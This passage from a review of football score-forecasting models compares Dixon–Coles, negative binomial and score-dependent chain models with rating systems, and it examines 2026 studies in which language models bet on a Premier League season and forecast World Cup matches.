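| Dependence, without team strengths | 25 | 94 | 105 | 80 |
| Dependence, with team strengths | 0 | 9 | −1 | 0 |
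| Negative binomial goals, without team strengths | 133 | 536 | 913 | 479 |
| Negative binomial goals, with team strengths | −1 | 15 | 6 | 11 |

Nearly all the dependence and overdispersion disappears once the model accounts for team strengths. The Dixon–Coles correction did no better than the alternatives. With team strengths included, its parameter ρ raised the log-likelihood by less than 0.25 in every league, whereas a useless parameter would raise it by about 0.5 on average.

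Some dependence remains in Germany, and some overdispersion remains in three of the leagues. A more flexible Sarmanov model with negative binomial goals, designed by Michels and colleagues, had the best AIC for Germany, France and Spain. But each club had one attack strength and one defence strength for the whole period from 2011/12 to 2021/22. A club that improved over those years would win heavily in some seasons and lose heavily in others, and a model with fixed strengths would fit that variation as overdispersion and negative dependence.

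They also tested the new model's forecasts on the last seven rounds of the 2021/22 Frauen-Bundesliga. Every club's final points total fell within its 95% prediction interval. They did not run a simpler model on the same matches, and over seven rounds the intervals are wide enough that most reasonable models would probably pass this test.

### Does ρ differ between leagues?

Lazarou applied the negative binomial versions to four men's leagues in 2023/24. In all four, the independent negative binomial and independent Poisson models had practically the same log-likelihood. In the Eredivisie, the top Dutch league, the estimated dispersion parameters were above 30,000. At those values, the variance of goals for a team averaging 1.6 per match exceeds the mean by less than 0.0001, so the negative binomial was practically a Poisson distribution with two unnecessary parameters.

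Lazarou sees evidence of overdispersion in Spain, where a negative binomial model had the lowest AIC, 2179.8 against 2180.5 for independent Poisson. But that model also shifted probability among nine scores, instead of the four in Dixon–Coles. Negative binomial goals alone did not improve the fit, so the small gain must have come from the nine-score adjustment.

His estimates are more useful for showing how ρ varies. His dependence parameter is ρ with the opposite sign, so the table reverses it. The last row is the estimate that Winkelmann and colleagues made for the Champions League:

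| Competition | ρ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Eredivisie, 2023/24 | −0.185 | 0.093 |
| Bundesliga, 2023/24 | −0.169 | 0.074 |
| La Liga, 2023/24 | −0.082 | 0.071 |
| Premier League, 2023/24 | −0.020 | 0.076 |
| Champions League, 2024/25 | +0.102 | 0.096 |

The values vary widely, but each comes from a single season. Their weighted average is −0.08, and if the true ρ were −0.08 in all five competitions, chance would produce differences this large about one time in seven. An average over several seasons or leagues is a safer starting point than any one of these values.

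### One set of scoring rates, three score matrices

In November 2026, Shelopugin and Sirotkin ran the cleanest and largest test. They trained a gradient boosting model to predict each team's goals from 52 inputs, such as recent goals, rest days, league and venue. They then built three score matrices from the same predicted scoring rates, using independent Poisson, Dixon–Coles, and a chain in which the rates depend on the current score, as in Dixon and Robinson's birth process.

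The goal model used seasons that began before 2021. A held-out tenth of those matches, 90,979 in all, supplied ρ and the chain's nine parameters. On 311,166 later club matches the log losses were:

- 0.583899 for independent Poisson
- 0.583638 for Dixon–Coles
- 0.583569 for the chain

These figures are averages of three yes-or-no losses, so they are lower than ordinary log losses. The correction improved the forecasts by 0.00026, and the chain improved them by 0.00033. With so many matches, the standard error of the first difference is only about 0.00003, so the correction's gain is almost certainly real. Its gain in RPS was 0.00005. Koopman and Lit's gain in England from letting strengths change, rather than using time weighting, was 60 times larger.

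The correction can be right and still bring only a small gain. Suppose every match had the scoring rates of the running example and the true ρ were −0.060, the value they used. Switching from independence to the correct model would then improve their measure by 0.00025, almost exactly the gain they observed. Ordinary log loss would improve by 0.0005. A correction this small can't improve forecasts of a win, draw or loss much more than this, however well it describes the scores.

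Shelopugin and Sirotkin compared the matrices with a modified version of Glicko, a rating system that tracks the uncertainty of each team's rating as well as the rating itself. It gives probabilities for the three results directly, without a score matrix, though it uses the goal model's expected total to adjust the chance of a draw. The log losses were:

| | Domestic club matches | International club matches | National teams |
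|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | 301,671 | 9,481 | 3,637 |
| Independent Poisson | 0.58454 | 0.56351 | 0.51946 |
| Dixon–Coles | 0.58426 | 0.56385 | 0.51946 |
| Chain | 0.58420 | 0.56329 | 0.51888 |
| Modified Glicko | 0.58455 | 0.55502 | 0.50006 |
| Average of chain and Glicko | 0.58108 | 0.55449 | 0.50162 |

In domestic matches, averaging the chain's probabilities with the rating model's lowered the loss by 0.0031, 11 times as much as the Dixon–Coles correction. The two forecasts used different information, with the goal model based on recent scoring and the ratings based on each club's whole history and the level of its league. For national teams, the ratings were so much better that averaging them with the chain did not help.

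The rating model's largest advantage was in matches between clubs from different countries. A model based on recent goals overrates clubs that score heavily in weak leagues. Shelopugin and Sirotkin started each club at a rating estimated for its league, and removing this feature raised the loss in cross-border matches by 0.044. Removing home advantage raised the loss over all club matches by 0.010. Both effects are far larger than any effect of the score matrices.

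The Dixon–Coles correction made international club forecasts slightly worse, by 0.00034, or about two standard errors. If the scoring rates were right, a loss of that size would suggest that ρ was near zero in these matches and that using the domestic value of −0.060 made the model predict too many draws. Winkelmann and colleagues also found too few draws in the Champions League. But the scoring rates were least reliable in these matches. If the goal model treated mismatches as fairly even, it would have predicted too many draws even before the correction added more.

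A separate ρ for each of the 252 leagues might work better than one shared value, but there is little to gain. If the true values varied between leagues with a standard deviation of 0.05, knowing them all exactly would improve log loss by only another 0.0002.

### Similar results from different scores

A more serious limit is that the test scored only wins, draws and losses. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, including a true ρ of −0.060, the correction would improve the log loss of a draw-or-no-draw forecast by 0.0005, about five times the gain for a forecast of whether the home team wins. For exact scores the gain would be 0.0012, twice the gain for match results. These gains are still small, but someone betting on draws or exact scores has more reason to use the correction than the overall comparison suggests.

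Match results also can't show whether a matrix has the right scores in it. The chain and the Dixon–Coles correction were almost equally accurate, yet they change the scores in very different ways. In the chain, a team leading by one goal scores 20% more slowly than its base rate and the trailing team 20.5% faster. Further adjustments apply at low scores. With the running example's scoring rates, they speed up both teams by 4% at 0–0 and slow both by 15% at 1–0 or 0–1. After the rescaling that keeps the average goals unchanged, the probabilities are roughly these, in percent:

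| | Independent | Dixon–Coles, ρ = −0.060 | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 1–0 | 10.7 | 10.0 | 13.2 |
| 0–1 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| 1–1 | 11.8 | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| 2–2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Any draw | 24.9 | 26.3 | 26.5 |

Both models raise the chance of a draw by about the same amount. Dixon–Coles makes 0–0 and 1–1 more likely, while the chain makes 0–0 less likely and gets most of its extra draws from 2–2 and other high-scoring draws. The chain also makes a 1–0 win much more likely, although 1–0 was rarer than independence predicts in the five big leagues between 2014 and 2019. The fair odds on 1–0 would be 10.0 under Dixon–Coles and 7.6 under the chain, so at least one of them would be badly wrong in an exact-score market.

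Shelopugin and Sirotkin warn against interpreting the chain's parameters too precisely, because different combinations give almost the same probabilities for the result. They chose the parameters to predict results, so the fit did not require the model to predict individual scores correctly. They plan to collect the minute of each goal, which would show directly how fast teams score at 0–0 and at 1–0.

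## 2026: language models tested against the market and Dixon–Coles

Changing the score matrix improves forecasts very little, so a clearly better forecaster would need better information about the teams. Language models can read injury reports, press conferences and tactical previews, which a model of past scores doesn't use. In 2026 researchers tested whether this helps by having language models bet through a past season, forecast World Cup matches before kick-off, and adjust a Dixon–Coles score matrix.

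Stronger models have since replaced most of those tested. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) included one of the newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in its World Cup study. US sanctions interrupted the data collection, leaving only 580 of the model's 1,248 planned forecasts. The main comparison excludes Fable 5, so the World Cup results below come from other models.

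### A season of betting

Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, gave five language models a simulated bankroll of £100,000 each and had them bet on the 2023/24 Premier League. The models worked as agents, meaning they could write and run programs. They started with results going back to 1993, player statistics from 2008 onwards, and past odds. On each of 120 matchdays, an agent saw the closing odds and could build or change a forecasting model. It then had to place at least one bet, of a penny or more, on a match result or on over/under 2.5 goals. The benchmark is named after the Kelly criterion and rewards growth in the logarithm of the bankroll.

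The odds had an overround of 5.3%. Each language model played the season five times, while Dixon–Coles and two human forecasters played it once:

| Bettor | Change in bankroll | Best run | Worst run | Bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human betting analyst | +5.1% | – | – | 39 |
| AI researcher, new to betting | −4.3% | – | – | 140 |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 |
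| Dixon–Coles | −15.4% | – | – | 249 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 |

Grady and colleagues write at one point that Dixon–Coles outperformed every language model, but in their results it beat only three of the five. Dixon–Coles's place just below Claude Opus 4.6 is also uncertain. Claude's five runs varied so much that their average has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. All the runs also used the same matches, so repeating them did not average out the luck of that season.

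These figures are changes in the bankroll, so they can't be compared with the returns on stakes in earlier betting tests. At a 5.3% overround, a bettor with no skill loses about 5% of each stake. Betting 1.3% of the bankroll 249 times would therefore lose about 15% of it, close to what Dixon–Coles lost. Dixon–Coles may have forecast about as well as the odds and paid the bookmaker's margin, or it may have forecast worse and staked less.

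Caution also explains some of the ranking. In one run, GPT-5.4 found that its log loss was 0.974, compared with the market's 0.971, and it bet a penny on 60% of the matchdays. That was sensible without an edge, but we can learn little from it about how well GPT-5.4 can forecast. The human analyst, who had two years' experience and a week to prepare, was also selective, trying about 260 inputs, keeping fewer than 10 and placing only 39 bets. Under the analyst's own model, those bets had a 38% chance of losing money overall, so a 5.1% profit is weak evidence of skill.

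### How the agents lost money

Six of the 25 runs lost the whole bankroll. Many of the agents' mistakes were in carrying out the task rather than in predicting football. In seven runs the agent wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes but never used it when betting, and in eight it declared the season over while matches remained. Kimi K2.5 once put 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton because of a badly formed command.

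The agents misjudged the chances of draws or outsiders in 22 of the 25 runs, and they lacked a general method for rating promoted clubs, also in 22. Luton had no Premier League matches in the data. On the opening night, Claude Opus 4.6's program gave newly promoted Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the champions, which at odds of 8.0 implied an expected profit of 221%. The agent staked 13% of its bankroll on a Burnley win, a draw and under 2.5 goals, and City won 3–0. This is an extreme case of a bettor choosing a bet that looks profitable because the model is wrong. A starting strength based on earlier promoted clubs, like the one Ridall and colleagues used, would have removed much of the error.

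Agents that kept updating their models through the season lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for those that never updated them. The gap probably overstates the value of updating, because the stronger language models also updated more often.

To judge the strategies separately from luck, Grady and colleagues asked people who had worked at betting funds to write a 52-point marking scheme. It gives points for features such as fractional Kelly stakes and special treatment of promoted teams. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average among the language models, with 26.5% of the points, while the human analyst scored 73.1%. When the researchers showed Claude the marking scheme in advance, it scored 55.0% and lost an average of only 0.7% over three runs. Three runs are too few to establish how much the scheme helped, but Claude could evidently carry out better strategies than those it chose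 without it.

When given more than 30 research papers, Claude used Dixon–Coles models more often, and its average final bankroll fell. Grady and colleagues see this choice as possible evidence of poor taste, because they consider Dixon–Coles outdated. They object to its time weighting, which they would replace with Bayesian estimates of changing team strengths. The criticism is fair, but such models have improved on time weighting only slightly, and a gain that small is unlikely to overcome a 5.3% overround.

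The 2023/24 season was also unusual, with 3.28 goals per match against a historical average of 2.67, and 82 draws when 97 would have been normal. If total goals follow a Poisson distribution, "over 2.5" has a probability of 50% at the historical average and 64% at that season's average. Any model that relied heavily on earlier seasons would have started by predicting too few goals and too many draws, and one with a half-life of a year would have corrected this slowly. A test on a low-scoring season could rank the same strategies differently.

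The language models may have had an advantage over Dixon–Coles, because their training data probably included the season's results. GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew the score of Burnley against Manchester City. Grady and colleagues told the agents to follow rules rather than rely on memory, and found no sign of cheating. The agents' heavy losses also suggest that they made little use of what they remembered.

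### The World Cup against the odds

Forecasts made before kick-off avoid the memory problem. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, asked four models with web access for probabilities about 24 hours before each of the 104 matches. Each model could also bet up to $100 of imaginary money per match:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Log loss | Return on stakes |
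|---|---|---|---|
| Betting market | 0.4688 | 0.807 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 0.806 | −18.1% |
| Grok | 0.4706 | 0.803 | +10.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | 0.814 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 0.820 | +3.7% |

The market had the best Brier score overall, and Ding and colleagues conclude that no model beat it. But Grok and Claude were slightly ahead on log loss. On Brier score, Gemini was just ahead of the market in the group stage, as were Grok, Claude and GPT-5.5 in the knockout rounds. The knockout odds were opening odds, probably older than the prices the models could look up online, which may explain why three of the four models beat the market there.

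Ding and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but results from Schröder and colleagues help show how much of the market's 0.0017 lead over Claude could be chance. Schröder and colleagues compared seven models' forecasts from two hours before kick-off with closing odds from about 24 bookmakers per match. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a Brier score of 0.497 and the market 0.498. The 95% interval for Gemini's advantage ran from −0.006 to 0.008, which implies a standard error of about 0.0036. If Ding and colleagues' comparison is about as noisy, the market's lead over Claude is only half a standard error. Detecting a true gap of that size would take roughly 1,800 matches, or 17 to 18 World Cups.

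The ranking of the models, like the gap, changed between the two studies. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last of four in one and first of seven in the other, while Claude Opus 4.8 came first and then fifth. The studies used different instructions and different times before kick-off, so the tasks were not identical. But if these differences can reverse the ranking, neither table is strong evidence of which model forecasts better.

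Scores from the two studies can't be compared directly either. On the same 104 matches, the market scored 0.469 in one and 0.498 in the other, a gap far larger than those between the leading forecasters. The market's favourite won 71 matches by the first study's count and 66 by the second's. Different odds could account for a little of this, but a likelier reason is that Ding and colleagues counted some knockout matches that went to extra time as wins, although 1X2 bets on them would have been settled as draws. They say they used the result after 90 minutes, but they describe only how they treated matches that went to penalties.

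### What the models took from the odds

A language model could match the market without forecasting anything by looking up the odds, removing the overround and repeating the result. The four models in the study by Ding and colleagues could have done this. Claude mentioned the betting market in all of its forecasts and GPT-5.5 in 92%. Each model's probabilities of a win for the first-named team had a correlation of between 0.97 and 0.99 with the market's. All four models had the same favourite in 92% of matches.

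Copying can't be the whole explanation, though. Gemini's forecasts stayed close to the market even though only 12% of them cited it. Schröder and colleagues also asked for every forecast twice, once with web access and once without, and the seven models' forecasts were almost as similar without it. Models trained on similar text may rate national teams similarly.

A day before kick-off and without web access, the models had an average Brier score of 0.535. A forecast of one third for each result scores 0.667 and the closing odds scored 0.498, so the models achieved almost four-fifths of the closing odds' improvement over equal probabilities. Web access improved the models' average to 0.512. This gain of 0.023 was statistically significant (95% interval 0.004 to 0.040) and clearer than any difference between the seven models.

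It is less clear which information from the web helped. With access, the models' explanations mentioned odds 60 percentage points more often and injuries or line-ups 53 points more often. Giving one group of models only the odds and another only the team news would separate their effects. Forecasting two hours before kick-off instead of 24 improved the score by just 0.002, even though line-ups become much clearer in that time. This suggests that late team news added little, but it doesn't rule out a larger benefit from news the models had already found a day before the match.

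The encompassing test on exact scores measured what matters to a bettor, whether combining a model's forecast with the odds improves on the odds alone. Neither World Cup study reports such a test, and the bets give only a rough answer. Claude bet against the market's favourite in 58% of its bets and lost 24% on those. Ding and colleagues say that opposing the market lost money for every model, but Grok made 33% on the five occasions when it did so. Betting a flat $100 on the favourite in every match would have returned 10%, about the same as Grok's overall result. With a standard error of around 7 percentage points, that profit could also be luck.

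### Picking one score

Two unrelated studies of the tournament have almost the same name. The first, *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), asked six models for one pick in each of seven betting markets. On average, the models picked the right result in 63.9% of matches, while always backing the bookmaker's favourite was right in 64.4%. The six models' majority vote was right in 65.4%, one or two matches more than their average, and Claude Opus 4.8 alone did better than the vote.

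The models predicted between 8 and 14 draws each when 27 occurred, which Wang, Bian and colleagues describe as conservative. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would probably have picked few draws too, because a draw is rarely the most likely of the three results. The models' probabilities are a better guide to whether they underestimate draws. In the study by Schröder and colleagues, the models gave draws an average probability of 24.7%, and 27.9% of matches were drawn, a difference well within chance.

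The models' choice of scores is more open to criticism. The six models picked 2–1 in 28% of cases. Under the independent Poisson model, a 2–1 home win is λμ/2 times as likely as a 1–0 win, so it is the more likely score only if λμ, the product of the two scoring rates, is above 2. In the running example it is 1.76. The models got the exact score right in 13.5% of matches, and the paper's baseline of predicting the same score every time did equally well.

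*WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems on results, exact scores and details such as line-ups, scorers and cards. The best, Claude Opus 4.7 with web search, correctly predicted 70.7% of results and 17.2% of exact scores. The most popular predictions in a group of human fans were right for 69.7% of results and 15.6% of scores, and the bookmaker BetVictor's favourites for 68.3% and 16.3%. One match accounts for about one percentage point, so Claude's leads amount to one or two matches, and the figures do not all cover the same set of matches.

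Schröder and colleagues found that letting a model search the web improved its forecasts, whereas Wang, Gui and colleagues found no reliable gain. The two studies gave different information to the models that couldn't search. Those of Schröder and colleagues received only the basic details of the match. Those of Wang, Gui and colleagues received a prepared file of squads, form, news and available odds, so that study mainly tested whether it mattered who collected the information.

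Because the systems agreed, they also made the same mistakes. All 13 forecast that Spain would beat Cape Verde 3–0 or 4–0, but the match finished 0–0. Twelve predicted a 2–1 win for the Netherlands over Japan, which ended 2–2. Before the tournament, all 13 named France, Spain, Brazil and Argentina as semi-finalists and so missed England.

### A language model with a Poisson formula

*Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting* (Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann, 2026) used several Gemini 3.1 Pro agents to forecast the last 56 matches of the World Cup. A quantitative agent collected statistics, estimated each team's scoring rate and calculated the most likely scores with the independent Poisson model. A news agent adjusted the scoring rates for injuries, tactics and other recent reports. A third agent criticised both forecasts, and a fourth combined them.

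Each forecast consisted of three scores with probabilities. As a baseline, the researchers gave both teams a scoring rate of 1.26 in every match, which always makes 1–1, 1–0 and 0–1 the three most likely scores:

| Forecaster | First choice correct | One of three correct | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative agent | 7 of 56 | 20 of 56 | 1.009 |
| News agent | 7 of 56 | 23 of 56 | 1.066 |
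| Combined forecast | 5 of 56 | 18 of 56 | 1.030 |
| Betting market | 11 of 56 | 23 of 56 | 1.033 |
| Same Poisson forecast every time | 8 of 56 | 14 of 56 | 0.607 |

Weighted points award each forecast score up to six points, with partial credit for near misses, multiplied by the forecaster's stated probability. Varghese and colleagues use this as their main measure, and the news agent beats the market on it. However, it is not a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster who doubles all the stated probabilities doubles the points, whatever the result. The news agent gave its three scores a total probability of 38.6% on average, compared with 35.9% for the market. Scaling the agent's points down to match the market's total probability gives about 0.99, below the market's 1.033.

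Always predicting 1–1 was right more often than any agent's first choice, but the difference of one to three matches in 56 is too small to show that this baseline was better at picking a single score. The agents were clearly ahead on the weighted points. Combining the forecasts did not help, probably because they were so similar. The quantitative and news agents shared at least two of their three scores in 50 of the 56 matches.

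The study gives some evidence on whether the agents copied the market. All of them were told not to use odds or bookmakers' predictions, and they still did about as well as the market on most measures. But pages containing this information weren't blocked, so an agent could have picked up the market's opinion from an article about team news.

None of these World Cup studies compared a language model with Dixon–Coles. Schröder and colleagues considered including it, along with Opta's forecasts and four other statistical models, but excluded them all because they could not confirm where each forecast came from, exactly when it was made, or that the code would reproduce it. This was reasonable, since a model fitted after the tournament could have benefited from knowing the results. The closest comparison between the two kinds of forecaster is therefore still the single betting season in KellyBench.

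### Adjusting a Dixon–Coles matrix

Liang used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to adjust the output of a Dixon–Coles model with score-driven team strengths. In one version, the language model used text about each match to rate both teams' attack and defence relative to their usual level. A formula then turned the ratings into new scoring rates, λ and μ. Before Bournemouth's 2–1 win at Newcastle, for example, the language model predicted that the visitors would exploit the space behind Newcastle's full-backs. The adjustment lowered Newcastle's scoring rate from 1.65 to 1.40, raised Bournemouth's from 1.40 to 1.71, and increased Bournemouth's chance of winning from 32% to 45%.

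Over 320 matches, the adjustments lowered log loss by 0.14%, or about 0.0013 per match, but in the last 99 matches they raised it by 0.24%. Liang concluded that one fixed formula could not convert every kind of news into goals, because the effect of an absence or a tactical mismatch depends on how the match develops.

Later versions kept the matrix unchanged and used the language model to reorder its most likely scores. The language model had to describe three plausible sequences of goals, starting from 0–0, and the final scores became its three choices. On the first 150 Premier League matches of 2025/26, the last version put the correct score first 22 times, compared with 15 for the matrix, and in its top three 46 times, compared with 40. Neither gain was statistically significant. The first 100 matches had also influenced the design, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have been trained on some of the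 results.

The language model ranked scores without giving probabilities, so its log loss can't be calculated. It offered no improvement in predicting match results: its first-choice scores implied the right result 75 times, compared with 80 for summing the cells of the Dixon–Coles matrix. In all 150 matches it rated a first goal more likely than none, which is true of almost any match, but it never included 0–0 among its three choices, and eight matches ended that way. With two scoring rates of 1.1 and Liang's ρ of −0.05, the Dixon–Coles matrix makes 0–0 the second most likely score, at 11.8%.
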